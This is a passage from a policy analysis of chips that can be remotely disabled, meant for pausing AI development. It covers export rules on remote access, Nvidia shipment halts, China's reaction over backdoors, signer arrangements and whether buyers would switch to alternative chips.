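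Accepting monitoring is also a much smaller concession than accepting a stop. The software only reads data from the chips, so it adds nothing to the expected losses from an ordered pause, a lapse, a targeted refusal or a hostile stop. The operator gives up some privacy and some of its engineers' time. If an operator refuses, Nvidia can only withhold its badge or its next chips, and the chips already installed would keep running. The requirement also leaves out hyperscalers and American neoclouds, so it doesn't show what Amazon or CoreWeave would accept.

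Within a year of describing the tool as optional, Nvidia required it for a whole class of customers. Buyers of chips that can be disabled might worry more about the speed of that change than about the software itself. A chip maker that promised to use an approval system only in a worldwide emergency, or to exempt small clusters, might come under similar pressure to widen its use. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Nvidia and an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. When Congress was close to requiring it through the Chip Security Act, Nvidia was promoting its own version as new technology.

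### A licence to go on serving some customers

On 19 November 2026 the American government began to control whom foreign data centres may serve. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, so they rented them in other countries, particularly Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set out the new rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A data centre that already provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries needs a licence to continue, and has 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions".

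Press reports differ on the dates here too. The bureau announced the rule on 15 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the bureau filed the text for public inspection on the 16th and the rule took effect on the 19th. Counting 90 days from the 19th gives a deadline of 17 February 2027.

The rule's threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power used in American export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators were H100s in one data centre, renting about 0.75% of them to Chinese companies would cross the threshold. Nvidia's own condition for partners was far looser. Tom's Hardware reports that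 it required them to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, which would have let the same operator rent up to 49,000 chips to Chinese companies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site displays.

Chips keep running on 17 February even if the licence hasn't arrived. An operator without the licence risks its future purchases and its legal position, but it can give up its Chinese customers and rent the same chips to somebody else. The licence is therefore much milder than an approval built into hardware, but the reaction was still strong. A cloud executive complained to the Financial Times, in a story republished by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, that the new rule came with "no guidance on execution". The executive said nobody knew how to apply as the deadline approached, and the result was "sheer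 chaos in the region".

Some operators may not know whether they need a licence. Many data centres in Malaysia rent space to companies that bring their own servers, and an analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) said that these landlords may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power. Most operators had also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The Malaysian trade ministry was still asking Washington for clarification days after the rule took effect. Signers of Petrie's licences would face the same difficulty if they wanted to refuse one company, since the company that uses a chip often does not own it.

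The rule also affects chips that operators had already bought. These can need a new authorisation if the operator later begins to use them for the restricted customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now holds that such rentals to Chinese companies had been unlawful since 2023, according to The National Law Review's somewhat sarcastic *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable.

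An operator that has just seen the bureau change the terms after a sale has good reason to distrust a promise that signers will withhold approval only in narrow circumstances. The bureau made that change without new hardware, and it will have to rely on paperwork and investigations to enforce the new terms. Signers who changed their conditions could enforce the new ones within a week.

The United States also came close to a targeted refusal on 24 November, when it put Megaspeed and six related entities on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), Malaysia then told data centres, through its investment agency, not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. If all the data centres a company uses obey such a notice,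 it loses the use of its chips almost as surely as if its licences had expired. Governments can therefore already do much of what is needed to cut off a single operator, and chips that stop without approval would mainly make this faster and harder to evade.

### The shipment halt and the effect on lenders

Within about ten days of the new rule taking effect, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to those countries and to Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. CNA's version of the story says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) describes it as temporary and cites a source who said a mechanism existed to release the shipments eventually,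 but it gives no date for their release.

The halt also affected operators without Chinese customers. Firmus, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, was planning two data-centre projects in Malaysia to support OpenAI and had agreed to rent computing power to Meta from sites across the region. These customers pose very little smuggling risk, but the servers for them still faced delay. A buyer of chips that can be disabled would face a similar risk if approval were refused to its whole country, because its own good conduct would not help.

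Lenders reacted before any operator was known to have lost a licence. In September, banks including Citigroup, ING, Natixis and UOB had agreed to lend up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud project that Nvidia is helping to develop. By late November they were asking whether the chips could legally be shipped to Indonesia and used there, and considering the chance that American licences would be delayed, denied or withdrawn, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. Efforts to bring in more lenders had stalled, and Zankore had drawn none of the money. CNA reports that some bankers also stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

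The need for permission caused harm in the weeks before anyone refused it, which fits poorly with Buterin's claim that an unused pause button would do little harm to developers. Lenders protect themselves before any refusal. A partner at the law firm Reed Smith told The Business Times that lenders might let borrowers draw funds for chips only after seeing a licence. With chips that can be disabled, a lender might similarly want to see a long record of signatures arriving on time, which wouldn't exist in the first years.

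The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though. Zankore's lenders did not know whether the chips would arrive at all, and the rule had appeared days earlier without instructions. A signing system that had run for several years, with published conditions for a pause, would worry them less. Bankers and analysts told The Business Times that lenders were not retreating from Asian data centres, and a property consultant in Malaysia told The Straits Times that investors had become more selective but had not left.

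The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites a cost model, used by the bank Natixis, in which a mostly debt-funded cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. An operator that was otherwise fully rented could therefore lose about six days in a 30-day month and still cover its costs. A 12-hour lapse in approval would use up a twelfth of that margin, while an approval that came a week late would leave the operator with a loss for the month.

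## What governments that buy chips have accepted and refused so far

A cloud company whose chips stop for a month loses a month's income from them. A government would lose money too, but it also has to consider who could stop the chips and what they might demand for restarting them. If a rival government controls approval, it can use that power as a weapon, and can gain merely by hinting that it might refuse.

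A rival would be most likely to refuse approval in a crisis, when the buyer needs its chips most, so the expected loss can't be calculated by treating the chance of a stop and the harm it does as separate numbers, as has been done so far. Suppose a serious crisis comes in 2% of years, the rival refuses approval in half of those crises, and a stop then does ten times as much harm as one in a quiet year. The yearly chance of a refusal is 1%, but the expected loss is ten times what the buyer would get by multiplying that 1% by the loss from a stop in a quiet year.

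A discount could cover the quiet-year loss, but it would not reduce the rival's leverage. It might even increase that leverage, because a government that buys more chips at a low price depends on them more. China's treatment of Nvidia since 2025 is the best-documented case of a government acting on this kind of fear, although fear was not its only motive.

### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after American restrictions in late 2023 blocked sales of its better chips there. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, and in July it relented, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*. Chinese buyers had just seen a foreign government cut off their supply of the chip and restore it within about three months.

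On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate "backdoors", hidden means of access that would let a manufacturer control a device remotely. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems in the most sensitive posts. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the backdoor risks of the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The statement cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature, but it cites no test of the chip.

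The regulator had come to base its main argument on Washington's own proposals. The Chip Security Act was before Congress, and a White House plan had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. Neither included a power to stop the chips. The regulator treated location checks and the ability to shut a chip down as parts of one threat. A government buyer has some reason to do so, since both depend on a foreign party keeping a connection to the chip after the sale.

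A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the largest fine Nvidia risked at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for the company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. When the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and private companies that could still buy them became wary.

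Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors, and later published a case against kill switches. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, still demanded "convincing security proofs", and Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said hardware backdoors could allow a remote shutdown, according to The Sun (Malaysia). Nvidia could not easily have met the demand for proofs, because it is very hard to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function.

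Chinese authorities then sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources. The notices were strongest on government and national-security work, by both state enterprises and private companies. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the same regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel orders for a different Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had also told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

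### Buying again, in small numbers

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. This time the main obstacle was Beijing. In January Chinese officials told technology companies to buy it only when "necessary", for example for university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

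By July Beijing had softened its position. Companies could get permission to use limited numbers of Nvidia chips to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase, and that regulators wanted most of the licensed chips kept in Hong Kong. Hong Kong could not power them, because Nvidia's stock of about 500,000 would need roughly 625 megawatts, more than the capacity of all the territory's existing data centres.

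In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At the $6.53 an hour that H200s rented for elsewhere, they could have earned about $2.8 billion a month. Chinese companies clearly wanted them. The unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server had tripled in a year to about $900,000, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card, worth over $35 billion at list price. Their government refused a foreign supplier's terms that the companies were willing to accept, and no ordinary discount would cover the cost of refusing.

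Then the American side stopped the supply. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The halt was useful evidence for any official in Beijing who had argued against depending on American chips. The H200s already in China kept running, but if they had needed American approval to operate, the same change of policy could have stopped them too.

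### Fear of a shutdown, or help for Chinese chip makers?

Beijing also had reason to turn Nvidia away because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing let in some H200s to ease a temporary shortage of training chips, while self-sufficiency remained the goal. Scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China after two members of Trump's cabinet called it outdated and said that selling it could hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

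Several of Beijing's choices are hard to explain by fear of a shutdown. The H20 and H200 are Nvidia chips of the same generation, so if one had a hidden off switch, the other probably would too. Keeping H200s in Hong Kong would not stop Nvidia from disabling them, but it would keep the mainland market for domestic suppliers. The regulator cancelled the RTX Pro 6000D orders days after Beijing accused Nvidia of breaking Chinese antitrust law (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*). Tom's Hardware reported that officials had concluded that Chinese processors now matched Nvidia's China-only products.

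Other choices fit the security explanation better. A government that only wanted to help Huawei would have had no particular reason to aim its strongest warnings at security work. Limiting the number of foreign chips also makes sense as a precaution, because a country would be harmed much less if 100,000 chips used for training stopped than if the chips running its banks and ministries did. Favouring domestic chips for inference also limits the harm a shutdown could do, although inference is the work that Chinese chips do best.

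Security concerns probably explain how Beijing treated sensitive work, and industrial policy probably explains most of the rest. Which motive was stronger may not matter much for chips that can be disabled. In 2025 the regulator had only an allegation. But the published specification for chips built to Petrie's or Buterin's design would include the power to stop them, so Beijing could exclude them for either reason without having to prove anything. If industrial policy is the main motive, no change to the signing rules would regain Beijing's approval.

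### What the Gulf conceded

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, accepted American conditions to get chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

G42 had begun making concessions earlier. It agreed to phase out Chinese hardware, and in 2024 it accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft that gave Microsoft's president a seat on its board. Both companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about the deal. Under a wider agreement in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and American companies were to run much of a planned five-gigawatt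 campus in Abu Dhabi.

In return, both countries gained access to chips that China could not legally buy, along with American partners for their plans to sell computing abroad. They gave up some privacy and a good deal of freedom to deal with China. The published terms don't let anyone stop a chip already in place. But if Washington ordered an American operator to shut down its part of the Abu Dhabi campus, the customers there would lose their service much as they would in a targeted refusal. The Emirates have therefore already accepted a good part of the risk of being cut off, at least by the US government.

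Gulf buyers are in a different position from Beijing, which probably explains most of the difference in their responses. They rely on the United States for military protection, have no advanced chip industry to promote, and had been told they would lose American supply if they used Chinese equipment. They accepted dependence on a government they already depended on, which does not mean they like foreign control. They might accept an American signer on similar grounds, but these deals do not show whether they would accept a panel of international bodies.

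### Europe's fear of being cut off

European governments buy much of their computing from American cloud companies, and few of them worried about losing it until 2025. In March of that year the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to press it towards peace talks. In May the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court.

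Microsoft had already tried to reassure European customers. In April 2025 it promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to write a continuity commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to use them if it ever had to suspend service. Amazon went further technically with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026. That cloud can keep running if it is cut off from the rest of the world, and staff who live in the European Union have their own copy of the source code.

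Microsoft's promise to contest an order is weaker than a promise to keep the service running, because a company that loses in court has to obey. Its French legal director acknowledged a similar limit in June 2025, telling a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data. The European Commission seems to have reached the same conclusion. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 scores bidders for its cloud contracts on eight aspects of independence and gives the most weight to the supply chain. A bid fails if it falls below the required level on any of them. In January 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on technological sovereignty by a large majority, citing Europe's reliance on other countries for more than 80% of its digital products and services.

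Europeans have found the local backup copies of code in Switzerland and Germany the most persuasive reassurance about cloud services. The equivalent for a chip that can be disabled would be a spare signing key controlled by a European government. Europe could use that key to keep its chips running if approval were refused to Europe specifically, but it could also keep them running through a global pause, which would defeat the chips' purpose.

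European governments have nonetheless kept buying the F-35 fighter, which depends on continuing American approval for software updates and spare parts. In March 2025, while Trump was demanding control of Greenland, the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted his part in choosing the aircraft. The Pentagon's programme office replied that the F-35 had no kill switch. Denmark ordered 16 more that October. Ministries seem willing to depend on a supplier whose refusal would hurt them gradually, especially when the alternatives are worse. An F-35 without support would become harder to fly over months, whereas a chip that needed a new signature every week would stop within days.

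### India and Southeast Asia

In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's access to its own email and documents, although no Indian law required this. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. The episode is a fair model of a targeted refusal, and it suggests that a government might have to worry about the laws of a third jurisdiction as well as those of the signer's country.

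Indian commentators have since applied the worry to chips. In his column on kill switches, Sharma imagined an active defence system shutting down because export controls required the manufacturer to switch off its processors. He warned that the next generation of chips might contain such a switch without customers knowing. This was his personal view, and the Indian government does not appear to have taken a public position on chips that need outside approval.

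Southeast Asian governments have mostly cooperated with Washington on enforcement while asking it for clearer rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for anyone exporting or passing on American AI chips. It also told its data centres to shut out Megaspeed. Neither step gave a foreign body power over a working chip. The halt in server shipments to four countries in the region has since shown governments there what happens when another government's permission is late, but how they would respond to the same dependence in hardware is a guess.

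### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can fear a supplier's off switch even when the supplier is domestic. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued.

In court filings, government lawyers claimed that Anthropic might switch off its technology or change how it behaved during military operations if it thought the armed forces had crossed its limits. An Anthropic executive answered in a sworn declaration that the company had no such power once the military was running the model, an answer that a supplier of disableable chips could not give. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the department's measures in March. The department clearly had other motives,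 including anger at the company's public stand, so the case is weak evidence of how much it feared a shutdown. It is better evidence that the department considered the risk of a shutdown a respectable reason to reject a supplier.

### Who would hold the keys

How a government would judge the chips depends largely on who has to approve their continued operation. Approval by a single foreign government is the worst case for any buyer that isn't its ally, because that government could refuse one country while approving others and choose when to do so. A Gulf state might accept chips that need Washington's approval. Beijing almost certainly would not, and Washington would not accept chips that need Beijing's.

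Vitalik Buterin proposes that international bodies issue signatures shared by all chips, so that they could not refuse approval to just one buyer. A rival could still try to press one of the bodies into withholding its signature, but that would stop the rival's own chips too.

That protection is weaker if the rival has fewer disableable chips. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of compute, and the first has 90 of them in disableable chips while the second has 40. During a pause, the first would have 10 units left and the second would have 60. The second country would lose a lot of compute, but it would have six times as much as its rival, and the first country's generals would notice this before they approved the purchase. Any government with a domestic supply of uncontrolled chips, as China has, would be in the second country's position.

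Buyers may find a group in which they have a vote more attractive, but the value of that vote depends on how many signatures the chips need. If the chips need signatures from *m* of the *n* members who hold keys, a pause takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals. In a group of five where all five must sign, any member can force a pause, so the buyer could stop everyone else's chips but couldn't prevent others from stopping its own. If three of the five must sign, a pause takes three refusals. If one signature is enough, the buyer can always keep its chips running.

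| Signers, with shared signatures | Could a rival stop only this buyer? | Could others impose a pause on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three international bodies, all of which must sign | No | Yes, any one of them |
| Five governments including the buyer, all of which must sign | No | Yes, any one of them |
| Five governments including the buyer, three of which must sign | No | Yes, any three of them |
| Five governments including the buyer, one of which must sign | No | No |

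A nervous government would ask for the arrangement in the last row, which would allow a pause only when every member wanted one, including the member whose own AI programme had caused the alarm. The third row is the most plausible compromise, though a government would then care a great deal about who the other four members were. All these answers depend on the signatures being shared. If the same group issued separate licences, three hostile members could single out the buyer as easily as one foreign government could.

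None of the arrangements addresses the suspicion that started the H20 affair. The Chinese regulator worried that the manufacturer might have hidden something in the chip, and even a well-designed signing scheme does not rule out a second, secret switch. A buyer that distrusts the maker would need to inspect the design as well as approve the signers.

Even with shared signatures, a pause could still be ordered, and a defence ministry would probably ask to be exempt. Such a request would be consistent with the Chinese notices, which were strictest about national-security work, and with the Pentagon's view that its operations were too important to risk on one company's decision. Vitalik Buterin's all-or-nothing rule is designed to prevent this kind of exemption. Exempt chips would need either separate keys, which would again make it possible to refuse approval to particular buyers, or no check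 at all, which would leave the chips uncontrolled.

The scheme could tolerate a few gaps. Vitalik Buterin proposes less than a total cut in compute, partly to avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries against their will. But small countries, old chips and military exemptions would all have to fit within the 10% of the world's compute left uncut, and if American and Chinese forces each took 5%, nothing would be left for anyone else.

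## Comparing the chips buyers could choose instead

A buyer who turns down a disableable chip still needs compute, so the decision depends on what else is available. For a buyer who counts only money, the comparison with an uncontrolled chip takes one line:

> Choose the disableable chip if its work per dollar × (1 − share of income lost to stops) exceeds the uncontrolled chip's work per dollar

The comparison should count everything the buyer spends to use each chip, such as power, buildings and the engineers who move software onto it. Suppose the chip that can be disabled does 100 units of work for a given sum, and an uncontrolled rival does 90. The expected cost of stops is about 1.4% of income if the yearly chance of a long pause is 1%, and about 7% if it is 5%.

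| Uncontrolled rival | Disableable chip's lead if stops cost 1.4% | Its lead if stops cost 7% | Yearly chance of a pause at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% worse (90 units) | 8.6 units | 3 units | 7% |
| 20% worse (80 units) | 18.6 units | 13 units | 14% |
| 40% worse (60 units) | 38.6 units | 33 units | 28% |

The disableable chip comes out ahead in all six comparisons, but its 3-unit lead in the top row is fragile. If a neocloud had to buy full insurance at 14% of its income, which a stand-alone insurer might charge, it would prefer a rival chip that was 10% worse, but not one that was 20% worse.

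The rule also leaves out what an uncontrolled chip could earn during a pause. If rents rose to 4.5 times their normal level for 18 months, its owner would collect more than five extra years of normal income. At a 5% yearly chance of a pause, the expected income of an uncontrolled rival that is 10% worse rises from 90 units to about 114, and the expected income of one that is 20% worse rises from 80 to 101. Both are higher than the disableable chip's 93.

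This hedge works only if governments let the uncontrolled chips run and let their owners charge market prices. If the law also shut down these chips in four out of five pauses, the expected gain and loss would roughly cancel, and the disableable chip would again be the better choice. The hedge is also worth less as more buyers adopt it, because compute would then be less scarce during the pause.

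### How a government's answer can differ

The same rule applies to a sovereign buyer that expects a stop in a crisis to do ten times as much harm as the lost income. A 1% yearly chance of a six-month targeted refusal would then be an expected loss equivalent to 5% of income instead of 0.5%, which does not justify buying a rival that is 10% worse. For this risk alone to justify a rival that is 40% worse, the buyer would have to think the harm was 80 times the lost income. That is believable for a ministry whose chips help run air defences, but hard to believe for a tax office.

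A government can therefore reasonably split its purchases. If it spends a tenth of its budget on uncontrolled chips that are 40% worse, it gives up 4% of its total computing and protects its essential work.

Some governments also value a domestic chip industry for its own sake. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the Chinese electronics company Huawei, said China could not accept others deciding whether to sell it chips, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. He conceded that Chinese accelerators were less powerful than imported ones but said their supply was guaranteed, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Xu was promoting his company's chips, but a buyer worried about being cut off would find his argument persuasive.

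### The alternatives on offer

| Alternative | Performance | Software | Supply | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend chips | Far behind Nvidia on calculation, closer on memory speed | Immature | Too few even for China | American restrictions, Chinese export permits |
| Other Chinese accelerators | Mostly behind Nvidia | Each maker has its own | Compete with Huawei for memory | Similar |
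| Chips already installed | Older, but already paid for | Mature for Nvidia chips | Fixed | Low, unless a new rule extends to them |
| Second-hand chips | Older, with some wear | Mature for Nvidia chips | Small | Depends on where they came from |
| Google's and Amazon's own designs | Competitive for many tasks | Good for their owners, costly for newcomers | Mostly for their owners' data centres | None if the rule leaves them out |

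Huawei makes the strongest Chinese alternative, the Ascend line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the Ascend 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has about half the calculating speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 does about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar as the 950DT, if the B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT $20,000. A buyer who considered only money would therefore choose the 950DT only if they thought the yearly chance of a long pause was almost one in two.

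However, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, meaning how fast data moves in and out of memory. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can write out a model's answers, so for some buyers it matters more than the gap in calculation. For them, any expected cost from stops, even 1.4%, would tip the choice towards the uncontrolled chip. Companies that run finished models would therefore have reason to switch before companies that train new ones.

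Software makes Chinese chips a weaker alternative than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. If bugs mean that an Ascend chip does useful work 10% less of the time than an Nvidia chip with the same specifications, it gets 10% less work done. But the gap may be closing. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has released tools that make Ascend chips easier for other developers to use. The same article includes a claim that leading laboratories no longer consider Nvidia's software so important, but that claim comes from Huawei's own chip-design arm.

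Few buyers outside China could get Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Xu said in September that Huawei could not meet demand at home and had no plan to expand fully abroad. It did supply limited volumes to some countries. Huawei's technology director for Europe told Lupa.cz that the company had no current plan to sell its AI chips there (*Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*). Tom's Hardware also expects Huawei's large systems to do much less work per watt than Nvidia's, which would deter buyers whose electricity is expensive or limited.

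Buying from Huawei carries legal risk too. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, and a cloud company that still needed Nvidia chips would not want to risk a violation. Lupa.cz reports that China is introducing export permits for its own AI technology, including chips. A foreign buyer that chose Huawei to avoid needing a signature controlled by Washington could therefore need Beijing's permission for its next order, though the chips it already had would keep running.

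Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon also sell or use their own accelerators. The amount they add to total supply is limited because Chinese designers compete for the same scarce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an accelerator's processor. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of output from CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the other designers expand.

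### Old chips and the hyperscalers' designs

The largest stock of uncontrolled chips is already in data centres. Researchers measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same rated computing power. The world had more than 15 million at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million during the year.

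Those 38 million H100-equivalents matter more to the strength of a pause than to a buyer's next order. For 90% of the world's compute to be disableable, there would have to be nine times as much disableable compute, or 342 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million in 2028, and at that rate producing 342 million would take about three and a half years. Retiring old chips would shorten that time, and selling more uncontrolled chips would lengthen it. Updating the firmware of existing chips, which James Petrie thinks may be possible, would shorten it most.

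A company can keep using its old chips, but if it needs twice as much compute, it has to buy more. Second-hand chips run familiar software and never need approval, but the supply is limited to what other companies give up. Some sellers also acquired their chips illegally. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for a small AI company but far too few for a hyperscaler.

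The hyperscalers have a better alternative because some of them design their own chips. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the most mature of these designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Amazon has a similar line called Trainium.

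A rule that applied when a chip was sold would miss a TPU that Google designed, installed and used itself, but a rule that applied to every large data centre would cover it. Missing such chips would matter a great deal, because hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Customers could also use TPUs through Google's cloud. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom, the American company that helps Google develop TPUs, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

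### Would controls hand the market to unregulated vendors?

Opponents of chip controls often argue that customers will simply buy from a vendor that has none. The controlled maker would then lose its sales, and the compute would end up where no signer could stop it. For disableable chips, the argument needs three things to be true of the same buyers at the same time:

1. They object to the control strongly enough to look elsewhere.
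2. An uncontrolled chip is good enough for their work.
3. Its maker can supply it in volume.

The evidence that buyers object strongly enough to choose other chips comes mainly from governments. Chinese companies, by contrast, have kept renting American chips abroad, even though an American rule could cut them off. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese use of foreign clouds to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Washington restricted such rentals in November, after the forecast, so the growth may not happen. Even so, the companies had accepted a real risk of losing the service to get better chips.

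Both sides of this argument tend to cite Nvidia's revenue from China. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that analysts at the investment firm Bernstein projected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would drop from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026. In the quarter to October, licensed chips for China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

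The drop shows that a leading supplier can lose a large market within two years, but not that buyers left because of a control built into the chip. American licences and Beijing's instructions caused most of the drop. Nvidia now has little business left to lose in China, and Congress may end what remains. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have agreed to add to the annual defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

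Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled in a year despite the lost sales, but only because other customers wanted every chip it could make. If supply exceeded demand, Nvidia could not replace the sales it lost when a customer left. The future market also matters. Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese demand for domestic AI chips could reach $67 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That is about a sixth of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

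Whether a rival chip is good enough depends on the task. For training, Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and the Institute for Progress expected about 65% of China's AI compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. If China, which has the strongest reasons to switch, is still expected to rely on American designs for most of its compute, a Brazilian or French cloud company is unlikely to switch because of a control. This argument is weaker for running finished models, where the Ascend's memory speed makes it more competitive.

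The argument that buyers could switch to Huawei is weakest on volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's are also much slower, so even if it exported every one and left none for Chinese customers, it could replace less than 4% of Nvidia's sales by computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar figure for 2026 even when it assumes 2 million Huawei chips, and estimates that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

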